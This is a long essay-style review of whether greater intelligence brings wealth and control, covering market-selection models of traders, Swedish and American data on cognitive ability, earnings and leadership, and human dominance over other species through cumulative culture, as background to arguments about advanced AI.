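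Attitudes to risk matter if traders can't choose how much to save. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that when everyone saves the same fixed fraction, a trader with correct beliefs but the wrong appetite for risk can lose everything to a less accurate trader whose bets are closer to the Kelly rule.

A trader whose share of wealth shrinks toward zero may still have achieved her own goals. Charlotte, who is impatient, wanted to spend early and did, which reduced her share. Growth in wealth share is therefore a poor measure of success among agents who differ in patience.

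### Luck, risk-taking and missing markets

The trader with the highest survival index eventually wins, but that can take hundreds of rounds. In the example, chance moves the logarithm of the wealth ratio by about 0.2 in a typical round, ten times Charlotte's edge. If she and David start level and are equally patient, the probability that she is ahead is 63 per cent after 10 rounds, 82 after 100 and 99 after 500. If she starts with 1 per cent, she has a 9 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and an 11 per cent chance of still being behind after 500.

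Over a small number of bets, wealth depends heavily on chance outcomes, so the most accurate bettors may not become the richest. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated fifty Kelly bettors, each with a different fixed belief about the probability of an event. The event occurred in three of fifteen rounds, and the richest bettors were those who had put its probability at about 3 in 15, whether or not that was the true probability. An agent with better judgement about wars or new technologies may never get to make enough comparable bets for its wealth to reflect that judgement.

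Some traders may also profit from mistakes. Economists call people who trade on worthless information "noise traders". De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, studied noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary and therefore take too much risk. These traders can earn higher average returns than rational investors, and the paper concludes that they could come to dominate the market. An earlier paper by the same four economists, *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, argues that noise traders make prices unpredictable, which deters rational investors from betting heavily against them.

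But high average returns do not ensure survival. Suppose a bet doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. Gamblers who stake everything each time have an average return of 20 per cent per round, and after 20 rounds their average wealth is 38 times what they started with. Only about one in 27,000 wins all 20 bets, though, and the rest are ruined. For this bet, the Kelly rule is to stake a fifth of one's wealth each round. This gives an average return of only 4 per cent per round, but a Kelly bettor with typical luck is about 50 per cent richer after 20 rounds.

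Blume and Easley raise two objections to De Long and colleagues' conclusion. First, the 1991 model holds prices fixed. If noise traders owned most of the market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational investors might be able to exploit this. Second, De Long and colleagues argued that although each noise trader's share of wealth tends to fall, a lucky few gain wealth fast enough to raise the group's share. Blume and Easley show, in a simpler model, that with any finite number of traders the group's share eventually goes to zero.

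The objections seem right about the long run, but when many people gamble, luck can determine who is richest for a while. If 100,000 people stake everything on each of those 20 bets, three or four of them will probably end up with a million times their starting wealth, while even a Kelly bettor who wins every bet ends up with only 38 times their starting wealth. For some time, the largest fortunes could belong to reckless traders, human or AI.

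The proofs also rely on complete markets, in which people can bet on every event they disagree about. Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset that will double the buyers' money. Charlotte, one of two buyers, knows the true return. David, the other, expects the asset to triple his money, so he saves more. By the tenth round, Charlotte holds only 2.5 per cent of their combined wealth. She can't profit from David's optimism because no contract lets her bet against it. In a more complicated version of the example, adding such contracts would reverse the result, and the optimist's share of the wealth would shrink towards zero.

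Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove that when a market has fewer contracts than possible events, any trader who survives could also have survived with some set of wrong beliefs. This is because different beliefs can lead to exactly the same trades. For instance, someone may badly misjudge how likely rain is compared with snow, but if the only weather contract pays the same for both, nobody can bet against that error directly. Coury and Sciubba also find cases in which a trader who is both mistaken and impatient survives and affects prices. No real economy has contracts on everything people disagree about, so some errors don't lose people any money.

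Economic growth can overturn the result even in complete markets. Blume and Easley give the formula for traders whose satisfaction from consuming an amount $c$ is $c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where a higher $\gamma$ means that extra consumption loses its value more quickly. (Logarithmic utility corresponds to $\gamma = 1$.) If the economy's resources grow at a rate $g$ per round, the trader with the highest value of

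$$s_i - \gamma_i\,g$$

ends up with nearly everything. Suppose that Charlotte has $\gamma = 2$, David has $\gamma = 1$, they are equally patient, and the economy grows by 3 per cent per round. Growth costs her 0.03 per round relative to him, more than the 0.0201 she gains from accuracy, so David wins. Economists usually call $\gamma$ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen without any risk. Charlotte expects to be richer later, cares little about having still more then, and so spends now.

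*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) was among the papers that found that selection can fail in growing economies. It also shows that irrational traders can affect prices after their wealth has become negligible, and reports related work in which such traders survive without affecting prices. *Market selection* (2017), by the same economists, gives general conditions for survival and for price impact. Prices guide what firms build and whom they hire, so even within a financial market, a trader's influence does not always match their wealth.

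Many of these failures require mistaken traders to save or invest more than accurate ones. Kendall and Oprea (2018) tested whether they do in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?* Participants divided their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on a difficult reasoning problem. Most formed severely biased beliefs and also spent too much, while the minority with unbiased beliefs spent close to the best amount, which added to their advantage from judging the securities well.

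### Traders that learn

Real traders revise their beliefs. *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two ways to do this in the same kind of market. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the chances of each outcome, assigns each hypothesis a probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. A no-regret learner, a type common in computer science, assumes nothing about where outcomes come from. It adjusts its bets to limit its *regret*, the gap between the logarithm of its wealth and that of the wealth the best fixed bet would have earned in hindsight. Computer scientists usually consider such a learner successful if its regret per round falls to zero.

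Learning to bet correctly is not enough to survive in a market. Easley and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio between two agents' wealth equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant set by their starting positions. An agent therefore survives only if its total regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. A Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the truth has bounded expected regret. The regret of good no-regret algorithms keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so their share of wealth shrinks toward zero against such a Bayesian, even though they end up betting correctly. The decline is slow. An agent that starts out knowing only that the chance of A lies between 0 and 1 loses roughly a factor of ten in relative wealth each time the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

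However, the Bayesian loses its advantage if the true probabilities are missing from its list of hypotheses. It then settles on the nearest hypothesis and keeps losing at a steady rate, so any no-regret learner eventually drives it out. Small random errors in updating also drive it out, even if they average zero, because its beliefs never settle. How long a slightly wrong Bayesian lasts depends on its rival. Against a perfect Bayesian, halving the error roughly quadruples how long the slightly wrong one can expect to hold at least half the wealth.

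Easley and colleagues ran a simulation in which the true chance was 0.7. The Bayesian, whose closest hypothesis was 0.8, competed against a no-regret learner that had 0.7 among its options. During the first 10,000 of a million rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time, because it quickly settled on a nearly correct answer while its opponent was still experimenting. Over the last 500,000 rounds, the no-regret learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

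Knowing the right answer in advance, or having it on a short list, helps more in these markets than a general ability to learn. A generally intelligent newcomer could lose to a specialist who already understands the market. The newcomer would do better where the specialist's understanding is slightly wrong, if it had enough rounds to learn. The survival theorems assume that the true probabilities never change, so they don't show who would win in a market that changes as its participants adapt to one another.

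### What follows for agents who start with less

Grace asked why Charlotte's share of control should grow if David starts with more. For wealth in a complete market, the model explains how this can happen and how fast. It supports the claim about intelligence, but only for the part of intelligence that consists of accurate belief. It does not support the claim that having more tends to bring a larger share, because two traders with the same beliefs and the same patience keep their initial shares for ever, however unequal these are. In the catching-up formula $\ln(1000)/(d-s)$, the advantage of size, $s$, is therefore zero, and $d$ is the edge per bet multiplied by the number of bets a year. In real markets $s$ may well be positive, for example because large investors pay lower fees or can afford better data.

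David can also stop the loss by declining to bet against Charlotte. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a Kelly bettor who scales down every bet acts exactly like one who moves partway from their own belief towards the market price. A trader who moves all the way makes no net bet and keeps the same share of the wealth. A saver who buys an index fund, which holds a little of everything in the market, does roughly the same. If David did this, Charlotte would have the only independent opinion, the price would rise to 0.6, and her share of the wealth would stay at 1 per cent.

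Deferring in this way is often wise. In an online sports-prediction contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the simple average of everyone's predictions beat 99.7 per cent of the participants. Charlotte therefore needs opponents who keep backing worse beliefs, and her own beliefs must be more accurate than the market price. No forecaster on ForecastBench reliably beat the market price. People could also pay for forecasts as good as hers. Whether existing AI systems earn money in markets is an empirical question that the model can't answer.

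The model takes several legal and political conditions for granted. Charlotte can enter the market and trade at the same prices as David, the losers always pay, and she keeps her winnings and bets them again. If an owner collected her winnings after every round, the owner would become richer and Charlotte would not. Her edge is 0.0201 per round, so a tax or fee of 2 per cent of her wealth per round would cancel it. David starts with 99 per cent of the wealth and can expect to hold well over half after 200 rounds. If wealth gives him any say over the rules, he could use it during those rounds to tax her, exclude her or close the market.

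## Cognitive ability, income and wealth among people

In the market model, a more accurate trader can need hundreds of rounds to grow rich, but real people have only one working life. Researchers have measured how much richer brighter people become in that time by matching test scores with surveys and tax records from decades later.

### Pay

*Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used a survey that has followed a representative group of Americans since 1979. Participants took a military aptitude test and, in 2004, reported their finances. Among these 7,403 people, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, after adjusting for various other differences between them. At that rate, someone with an IQ of 130, in the top 2 per cent, would earn $7,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone with an IQ of 100.

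Sweden has more complete data, because for decades its army tested almost every man at about 18. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1975 to their tax records for 2005 to 2007. Almost 1.2 million of them had earnings from work. Men who scored one standard deviation (SD) higher earned about 20 per cent more, but ability accounted for only about a twentieth of the variation in earnings. If scores and earnings both follow bell curves, this means the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen men earns more about 57 per cent of the time.

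The evidence conflicts on whether the link is stronger or weaker among the people who earn most. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that the average ability of 59,387 Swedish men rose with their wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that family resources or luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does.

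Finland and Norway do not show the plateau found in Sweden. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, studied over 350,000 men in each country and found that average ability rose fastest among the highest earners. The top 1 per cent scored about one standard deviation above median earners, and almost none of them had very low scores.

The two studies disagree about how steeply ability rises with earnings at the top, but they differ little on how able the top earners are. In all three countries, the best-paid 1 per cent of men score on average about one SD above the middle, a level that roughly a sixth of all men exceed. Ability can also rise steeply at the top without any special reward for exceptional ability. Suppose that ability and earnings follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings are then on average 0.51 SD above the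 mean in ability, and the top 1 per cent are 1.07 SD above it. Ability rises about as much from the 90th percentile to the top 1 per cent as from the median to the 90th percentile, because earnings are more spread out at the top. The Finnish and Norwegian pattern is therefore roughly what a moderate correlation would produce, whereas the Swedish plateau needs explaining.

One possible explanation is that Keuschnigg and colleagues measured wages, while people with high incomes can often take part of their pay as dividends. Bastani and colleagues report that abler Swedes shift income this way to avoid the higher tax on earnings, which would remove some of the cleverest people from the highest wage earners. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early analysis of the Finnish data, tested a related idea by leaving out business income, and the result barely changed.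 That does not rule out the explanation for Sweden, where the tax rules differ.

Sample selection could also explain the pattern. Of the 670,203 men who entered the workforce between 1991 and 2003, Keuschnigg and colleagues kept fewer than a tenth, partly because they required eleven years of work records around the age of 40. The top 1 per cent of their sample is only about 590 men. Chance could explain a dip in a group that small, but not a flat line across the whole top tenth, which contains nearly 6,000 men.

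Terviö also suggests that future top earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. Sweden tested men before military service, including those who never served, while Finland tested conscripts in their first weeks of service, so men who never served are missing from the Finnish data. But over 85 per cent of the top tenth of Finnish earners had served, so the missing men would have to be very unusual to change the result. *IQ & Income*, a blog post, proposes that the Swedish study measured men's earnings too early in their careers. This can't be the main reason, since both studies measured earnings at about 35 to 45. Terviö could think of no economic mechanism that would make Sweden so different and called the conflict a mystery.

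Even if the plateau is real, it doesn't show that extra ability stops raising income. Suppose firms filled all their best jobs by lottery from among people who had passed a hard exam. Average ability would then be the same in a good job as in an extraordinary one, but more intelligent people would still be more likely to pass the exam and so to get one of these jobs.

### Wealth and investment returns

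The argument about control of the future concerns what agents accumulate, and Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth once the regressions allowed for other factors. A higher IQ did not reliably keep people out of financial trouble either. According to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), 12.1 per cent of people with an IQ of about 90 had reached the limit on a credit card, against 5.4 per cent at 115, but the proportion rose again at higher IQs. Among those above 125, 11 per cent occasionally missed payments. Zagorsky suspected that people with high IQs earn more but save too little.

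Swedish tax records show a very different pattern. Bastani and colleagues used them to study income from capital, meaning interest, dividends and profits from selling assets. Men who scored one SD higher in cognitive ability had about 75 per cent more of this income. (The paper gives a rougher figure of 60 per cent, but its estimate of 0.56 on a logarithmic scale converts to 75 per cent.) The estimate for earnings on the same scale is 0.18, so ability predicts capital income about three times as strongly. Men were also eight percentage points more likely to have any capital income for each additional SD in ability.

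Army psychologists had also interviewed the men and rated their social maturity, energy and emotional stability. This "non-cognitive" rating predicted earnings about as well as the ability test did, but predicted capital income only half as well. These traits may help people more at work than in investing.

Men with higher cognitive ability also earned higher returns on what they owned. Men one SD higher in ability earned 0.08 percentage points more a year on bank deposits (the average return was 1.1 per cent), 0.14 points more on housing (average 14.6) and 0.83 points more on listed shares (average 15.3). These figures are the closest in this literature to a measure of the advantage from greater ability, which is small. If two men one SD apart reinvested everything and the difference in share returns persisted, the abler man's portfolio would take nearly a century to double relative to the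 other's. If he started with a tenth as much, he would need about 320 years to catch up.

Even that may overstate the skill involved. A follow-up paper, *The Capital Advantage* (Bastani, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), finds that more able people are better at choosing high-return stocks, but also hold more risky assets, which pay more on average to compensate for the risk. Returns on shares also varied so much between men that ability accounted for well under 1 per cent of the variation. But the men could choose only among ordinary investments, and most of them probably spent little time choosing.

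Returns differ by only a few per cent, so they cannot explain much of the 75 per cent gap in capital income. Most of the gap must come from abler men owning more assets, or different kinds of assets. Some of it is probably pay for work, because an owner can take dividends from his own company instead of a salary, and the tax system counts dividends as capital income. The true difference between the two markets may therefore be smaller than a factor of three. However, ability also predicts interest on bank deposits slightly better than it predicts earnings, and that interest is not pay for work.

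Ability goes with much more capital income in Sweden but no more wealth in America. Part of the difference may be statistical. Fortunes vary enormously, so Zagorsky's sample of 7,403 can easily miss a real effect, whereas Bastani and colleagues had almost a million men with capital income. Zagorsky also compared people in similar circumstances. If intelligence helped to create those circumstances, for example by getting someone into a better school or job, the comparison leaves out part of its effect. The studies also measured different outcomes, since people can have a valuable house and no capital income, or capital income and large debts.

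National differences may matter, but other American evidence is closer to the Swedish result. Bastani and colleagues cite a study of 20,000 Americans in which a genetic score associated with education predicted wealth at retirement, even after the researchers controlled for schooling and lifetime earnings. The follow-up paper also finds that Swedes with higher cognitive ability save more, the reverse of what Zagorsky suspected about Americans. Zagorsky's result is therefore weak evidence that intelligence doesn't help people build wealth, though it is better evidence that many intelligent people fail to do so.

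### Chief executives and politicians

A chief executive or a mayor directs resources that belong to other people, often far more than anyone could save from a salary. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same Swedish army tests to study 26,000 men who ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a company with over 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets was in the top 17 per cent of men for cognitive ability, the top 8 per cent on the psychologists' rating and the top 26 per cent for height. He was in the top 5 per cent on a combination of the three traits, weighted by how well each predicted becoming a chief executive. The psychologists' rating had almost twice the weight of cognitive ability.

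The median head of a large company had pay in the top 0.1 per cent. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still nearly 10 times as much after the researchers allowed for the three traits, so the traits explain about a tenth of the pay premium. (In a 2014 draft, Adams and colleagues had put the pay in the top 0.2 per cent and the explained share at less than a quarter.) For every head of a large company, over a hundred other men with better traits than the median head worked as lower-ranking managers. They had apparently chosen the same career, so a lack of interest in business doesn't explain why they rose less far.

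Chief executives' traits rise steadily with the size of their company and with their pay, without the plateau seen in the wage data, although they explain little of the differences in either. Adams and colleagues also discuss a theory from several economists that would explain how high pay can go with small differences in talent. A manager who adds 0.1 per cent more to the value of a 10-billion-krona company than the next candidate is worth an extra 10 million kronor to its owners. In a small firm, the same manager would be worth almost nothing extra. If the theory is right, a slight advantage in ability can be very valuable to someone who already controls large resources, but only once the owners have appointed them.

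Politics selects for ability to about the same degree. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, combined the army tests with records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010. Mayors scored 0.68 SD above the average man in cognitive ability, and members of parliament 0.84 SD. Politicians who won seats scored higher than candidates who did not. Family privilege doesn't explain these differences. Elected politicians outscored their siblings by 70 per cent as much as they outscored the population, and the earnings of local councillors' fathers were almost perfectly representative of the country.

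Swedish mayors had the same average cognitive score as heads of companies with 25 to 250 employees. Doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists all scored higher than mayors, though the academics had among the lowest scores for leadership. So in Sweden, the country with the best data, the people with the highest test scores are mostly not the ones in charge. Politicians elsewhere may differ, because Sweden has proportional representation, strong parties and cheap campaigns.

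### How much of the link is causal

The evidence is observational, so part of the link between ability and income may come from other factors, especially family background. Bastani and colleagues repeated their analysis with several controls. Their estimates below, converted to percentages, show the difference in income associated with one extra standard deviation of ability.

| Men compared | Extra earnings from work | Extra capital income |
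|---|---|---|
| All men | 20% | 75% |
| Men with the same education | 8% | 30% |
| Men with the same education and occupation | 3% | 19% |
| Brothers | 15% | 40% |

The comparison of brothers is the most informative about causes, because they usually grow up in the same home with the same parents. It suggests that family background accounts for about a fifth of the link with earnings and two fifths of the link with capital income, measured on the logarithmic scale. The comparison is imperfect because brothers still differ in personality, and because errors in the test scores matter more when the true differences are small, which pushes the estimates down. Controlling for inheritance made hardly any difference.

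The rows for education and occupation need to be read differently. Ability helps people get into university and then into well-paid occupations, so comparing people with the same degree and job removes much of ability's effect on their earnings. Falch and Sandgren (2008), in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, used ability at age ten, before anyone had chosen how long to stay in school, and concluded that most of its effect on earnings comes through education. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, found that cognitive ability and conscientiousness also affect earnings through education, while extraverts got less education and more work experience.

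Earnings depend on family background as well as ability. *Wages and their impact on individuals, households and firms* (2025) includes an essay, written with Martin Nybom and Jan Stuhler, on why the children of richer Swedes earn more. Differences in how well their employers pay account for about a third of the link between parents' and children's incomes. Differences in skill do not explain why the children of richer parents start their careers at better-paying firms, but they do mostly explain why the gap later widens. This is evidence for both tendencies in Grace's two characters, since David's background gets him a better first job and Charlotte's ability gets her promoted faster afterwards.

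Ability thus raises people's earnings largely through schools and employers that reward it. An AI system has no career of this kind. It might struggle without credentials or the legal right to hold a job, or it might not need them if customers can test its work.

### The narrow human range

Grace concludes that intelligence is a modest factor in human success, and adds that geniuses today live much like everyone else. The data on pay and positions of command support this, but a 75 per cent difference in capital income is harder to call modest. So is a finding that Terviö cites from other Finnish research. Most men with the top score in a visual reasoning test did not become inventors, but about 7 per cent did, compared with less than 1 per cent of those who scored below the median.

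Defenders of the argument reply that people are too alike for such data to reveal what intelligence can do. As with the volunteer forecasters, a narrow range of ability shrinks the correlations. Differences in strength between warehouse workers probably explain little of their pay. A forklift truck can lift so much more than any of them that it changed how warehouses work, and no study of the workers' muscles would have predicted that. (The extra money went to the owners of the trucks.)

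Grace answers that people are not so alike, and points to the very wide range of human skill in chess. By the Elo formula, a club player rated 1,600 can expect to score about three points in a thousand games against a grandmaster rated 2,600. Grace's argument is that people already differ this much in mental ability, and the differences haven't given the most able people control of much.

Chess is good evidence that people vary widely in what they can do. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, since much of the gap between club players and grandmasters comes from years of practice at one game. Winning at chess also brings much money or power to only a handful of players, so we wouldn't expect the strongest players to hold positions of power. The argument about AI concerns skills that do bring resources, such as business, science and persuasion. Nobody has a scale like chess's Elo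 ratings for these skills that would show how far apart people are, or how far a machine could surpass the best of them.

Chess also offers some support to the other side. The best programs are rated several hundred points above the world champion, a smaller gap than the one between the champion and an ordinary club player, yet the champion has almost no chance of beating them. So when skill decides a contest, a machine can win nearly every time even if its lead over the best human is smaller than the range among humans.

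IQ-type scores cannot settle the matter because they measure rank. A score one SD above the mean places someone above 84 per cent of people, but it does not measure how much more able that person is in any absolute sense. The Swedish test also puts the top 4 per cent of men, those at least 1.75 SD above the mean, into a single class, so its data cannot show differences among them. If Bastani and colleagues' estimates were nevertheless extended to an agent ten SDs above the mean, it would earn about six times as much from work as the average man and have about 270 times as much capital income. The comparison of brothers would reduce those figures to about 4 and 28. The answer depends almost entirely on which human pattern is extended, and no human has ever been able to test any of these extrapolations.

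## Shared knowledge and the dominance of humans over other species

Studies of pay and political office compare only humans with one another. The gap in ability between humans and other animals is far wider, and many arguments about AI start from it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "the gorilla problem" to mean the question of whether people could stay in charge of machines much more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom asks why chimpanzees never switched humanity off, and answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. AI Impacts bases its version of the species argument on the observation that humans usually win conflicts with other animals over land.

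### How far humans dominate

One measure of dominance is biomass, the total weight of a group of living things. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36 per cent of mammal biomass, their livestock and pets 59 per cent, and wild mammals, including whales, 5 per cent.

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, slightly more than termites (0.05 billion). Arthropods, the group that includes insects and crustaceans, contain about 1 billion tonnes. Humans make up about 3 per cent of animal life by weight and a hundredth of 1 per cent of all life. Yet human activity has roughly halved the total mass of plants since civilisation began.

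Biomass is a poor proxy for control. Cattle make up 38 per cent of all mammal biomass, more than people do, but they don't control anything. Their weight is a sign of human dominance only because people decide how many cattle there are and what happens to them.

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, and humans and their domestic mammals about the same. Humans and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. The share made up of humans and domestic mammals rose from about half to about 95 per cent in less than two centuries, far too quickly for a change in the human brain to explain. Our World in Data attributes the growth to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, better crops and cleared land. But humans endangered other species long before they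 had any of these. Bar-On and colleagues note that humans contributed to the loss of around half of all large land mammal species between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago.

Among other animals, intelligence hardly seems to correlate with control over the environment. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over their surroundings than gnats do. Gorillas are among the most intelligent animals but live only in a few African forests, while rats live almost everywhere.

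One reply is that only a very large gap in intelligence matters. A LessWrong post, *A response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI*, suggests that humans probably could not have pushed rhinos towards extinction if humans had been only 500 per cent more intelligent than rhinos. The percentage has no clear meaning, but the general idea fits the facts. However, only one species has ever dominated in this way. Humans differ from rhinos in many respects besides intelligence, and a single case can't show which differences mattered. AI Impacts' *Scenario* concludes that the species argument is somewhat suggestive but does not appear to be valid as it stands, though a valid version might be possible.

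### How knowledge accumulates

The psychologists Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that humans succeed by reasoning about cause and effect, and that wherever people live, they can invent the tools, traps and poisons they need and tell one another about them. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that nobody is clever enough to work out how to live in even one such place, and that people depend on *cumulative culture*, knowledge and techniques that build up over generations as people copy and improve on one another.

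Copying alone would not produce this. Suppose that behaving in the right way for current conditions brings a benefit of 10, that the effort of working out the right way for oneself reduces this by 2, and that conditions change in one generation out of ten, which makes old behaviour worthless. People who work things out get 8. The first few copiers get 9 on average, because they avoid that effort and have a 90 per cent chance that what they copy is still right. So copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be long out of date. Once about 56 per cent of people copy, the copiers also get only 8, and everyone is exactly as well off as if nobody had ever copied. Boyd and colleagues call this kind of copying free riding, because copiers use information without adding any.

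Knowledge accumulates only if copying also improves what there is to copy. People can work out what is easy to observe themselves, and copy the rest. They can start from a bow that already works and alter it slightly, which is much easier than designing one from nothing because about half of very small changes to an imperfect design improve it, while most large ones ruin it. They can also copy whoever does best, combining the shape of one person's bow with another's way of attaching the sinew, without knowing why either works.

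The kayak keel of West Greenland developed in this way. Hunters there could not fire guns from their kayaks, because the kayaks veered off course as soon as the hunters put down their paddles. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies anyway and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. There the plates steadied the kayak well enough for shooting, and fifty years of small improvements turned them into the modern keel.

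The number of people learning from one another may matter too. In a model that Joseph Henrich published in 2004, everyone in each generation copies the most skilled member of the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and surpass it. With a bell curve for the luck (Henrich used a different curve, but size has the same kind of effect), average skill changes in each generation by

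$$\sigma\,m(N) - L,$$

where $L$ is the skill that an average learner loses in copying, $\sigma$ is the spread between learners, and $m(N)$ is again the expected largest of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. If $L$ is $2.8\sigma$, a group of 100 loses $0.29\sigma$ per generation, while a group of 1,000 gains $0.44\sigma$. A small group could therefore gradually lose a difficult craft that a large one would keep improving, even if their members were equally intelligent.

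As shared knowledge grows, each learner starts further ahead. People can also divide that knowledge among themselves, so they can use things like telephones that hardly any of them could build. *The origins of human cumulative culture* defines collective intelligence as the ability of groups to solve problems better than individuals can, and attributes its growth partly to a division of labour that spreads knowledge across many people.

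Grace illustrates the result with Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob also has far better means of working with other people, including banks, instant messages and the internet, while the most organisation Alice sees is an occasional meeting of several tribes. Bob's power comes largely from intelligence, very little of which is his own.

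### Stranded explorers and lost tools

In 1845 the British explorer John Franklin set out to find the North-West Passage with two well-equipped ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the anthropologist Robert Boyd points out in *Culture* that the Inuit had raised families in the region for at least 700 years. They wore layered caribou skins, lived in snow houses heated by seal-fat lamps, and harpooned seals at their breathing holes. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned these skills from the local Netsilik people, and his crew survived.

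This isn't a controlled experiment. Franklin's crew was much larger than an Inuit hunting group, so the land might not have fed them however skilled they were, and lead from their tinned food may have weakened them. Still, these intelligent men failed to work out how to survive there, despite having two years and every reason to try.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better case, because they lost skills that their own people had once had. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, three-pronged fishing spears or bows, so it couldn't hunt caribou and caught few fish, though the streams were full of them. People remembered these tools but couldn't work out how to make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862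 and showed them how, they took up the tools at once, and their shrinking population began to grow. According to Boyd and colleagues, the Polar Inuit's new kayaks at first resembled the Baffin Island type and not the West Greenland one, which suggests that they copied the design rather than reinventing it.

Tasmania is the best-known and most disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and Henrich designed the model above to explain why Tasmanian tools apparently became simpler afterwards. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents, not from the most skilled craftsman. In simulations where everyone learns only from a parent, or copies whatever is most common, the effect of population size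 disappears. A smaller group could also make up for lost talent by practising more, or accept the loss. If disease shrinks a village and its nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100, the villagers may do nothing, because they have fewer people to feed.

The facts about Tasmania are also in doubt. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) reports that the archaeological record there conflicts with the model. Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* notes that they went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. The same paper describes an experiment in which chains of people built paper planes. Later planes in a chain flew further when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four, possibly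 because the extra examples overwhelmed their memory.

Some evidence supports an effect of population size. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. Mark Collard later co-wrote the 2016 critique. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* describes how other researchers have pointed to small populations with very complex technology, and the Inuit of King William Island seem to be such a population. Population size is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a population knows. The claim that a population's technology depends on inherited knowledge is much safer, and the criticism of the Tasmanian case does not weaken it.

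### Tests of children and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, looked for the source of this capacity by giving 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same margin on every kind of task.

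On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. The chimpanzees beat the children at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward. On social tasks, such as learning by watching or understanding a pointing finger, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes 33 to 36 per cent.

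Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that comparisons of this kind do not isolate the difference between species. The children had grown up among people who often point at things, while most of the apes lived in institutions and took the tests in cages. The apes in Herrmann and colleagues' study were also between 3 and 21 years old. In an earlier study of pointing, two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. If the critics are right, some of the social gap comes from a human upbringing rather than human genes.

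The tie on physical tasks is also hard to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for ravens. These animals may all be equally clever, or the tests may be too coarse to tell them apart. Human adults also reason about physical objects far better than toddlers do. That improvement may come from culture or from brain growth, and testing children at two and a half cannot separate the two effects.

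### Whether the two explanations compete

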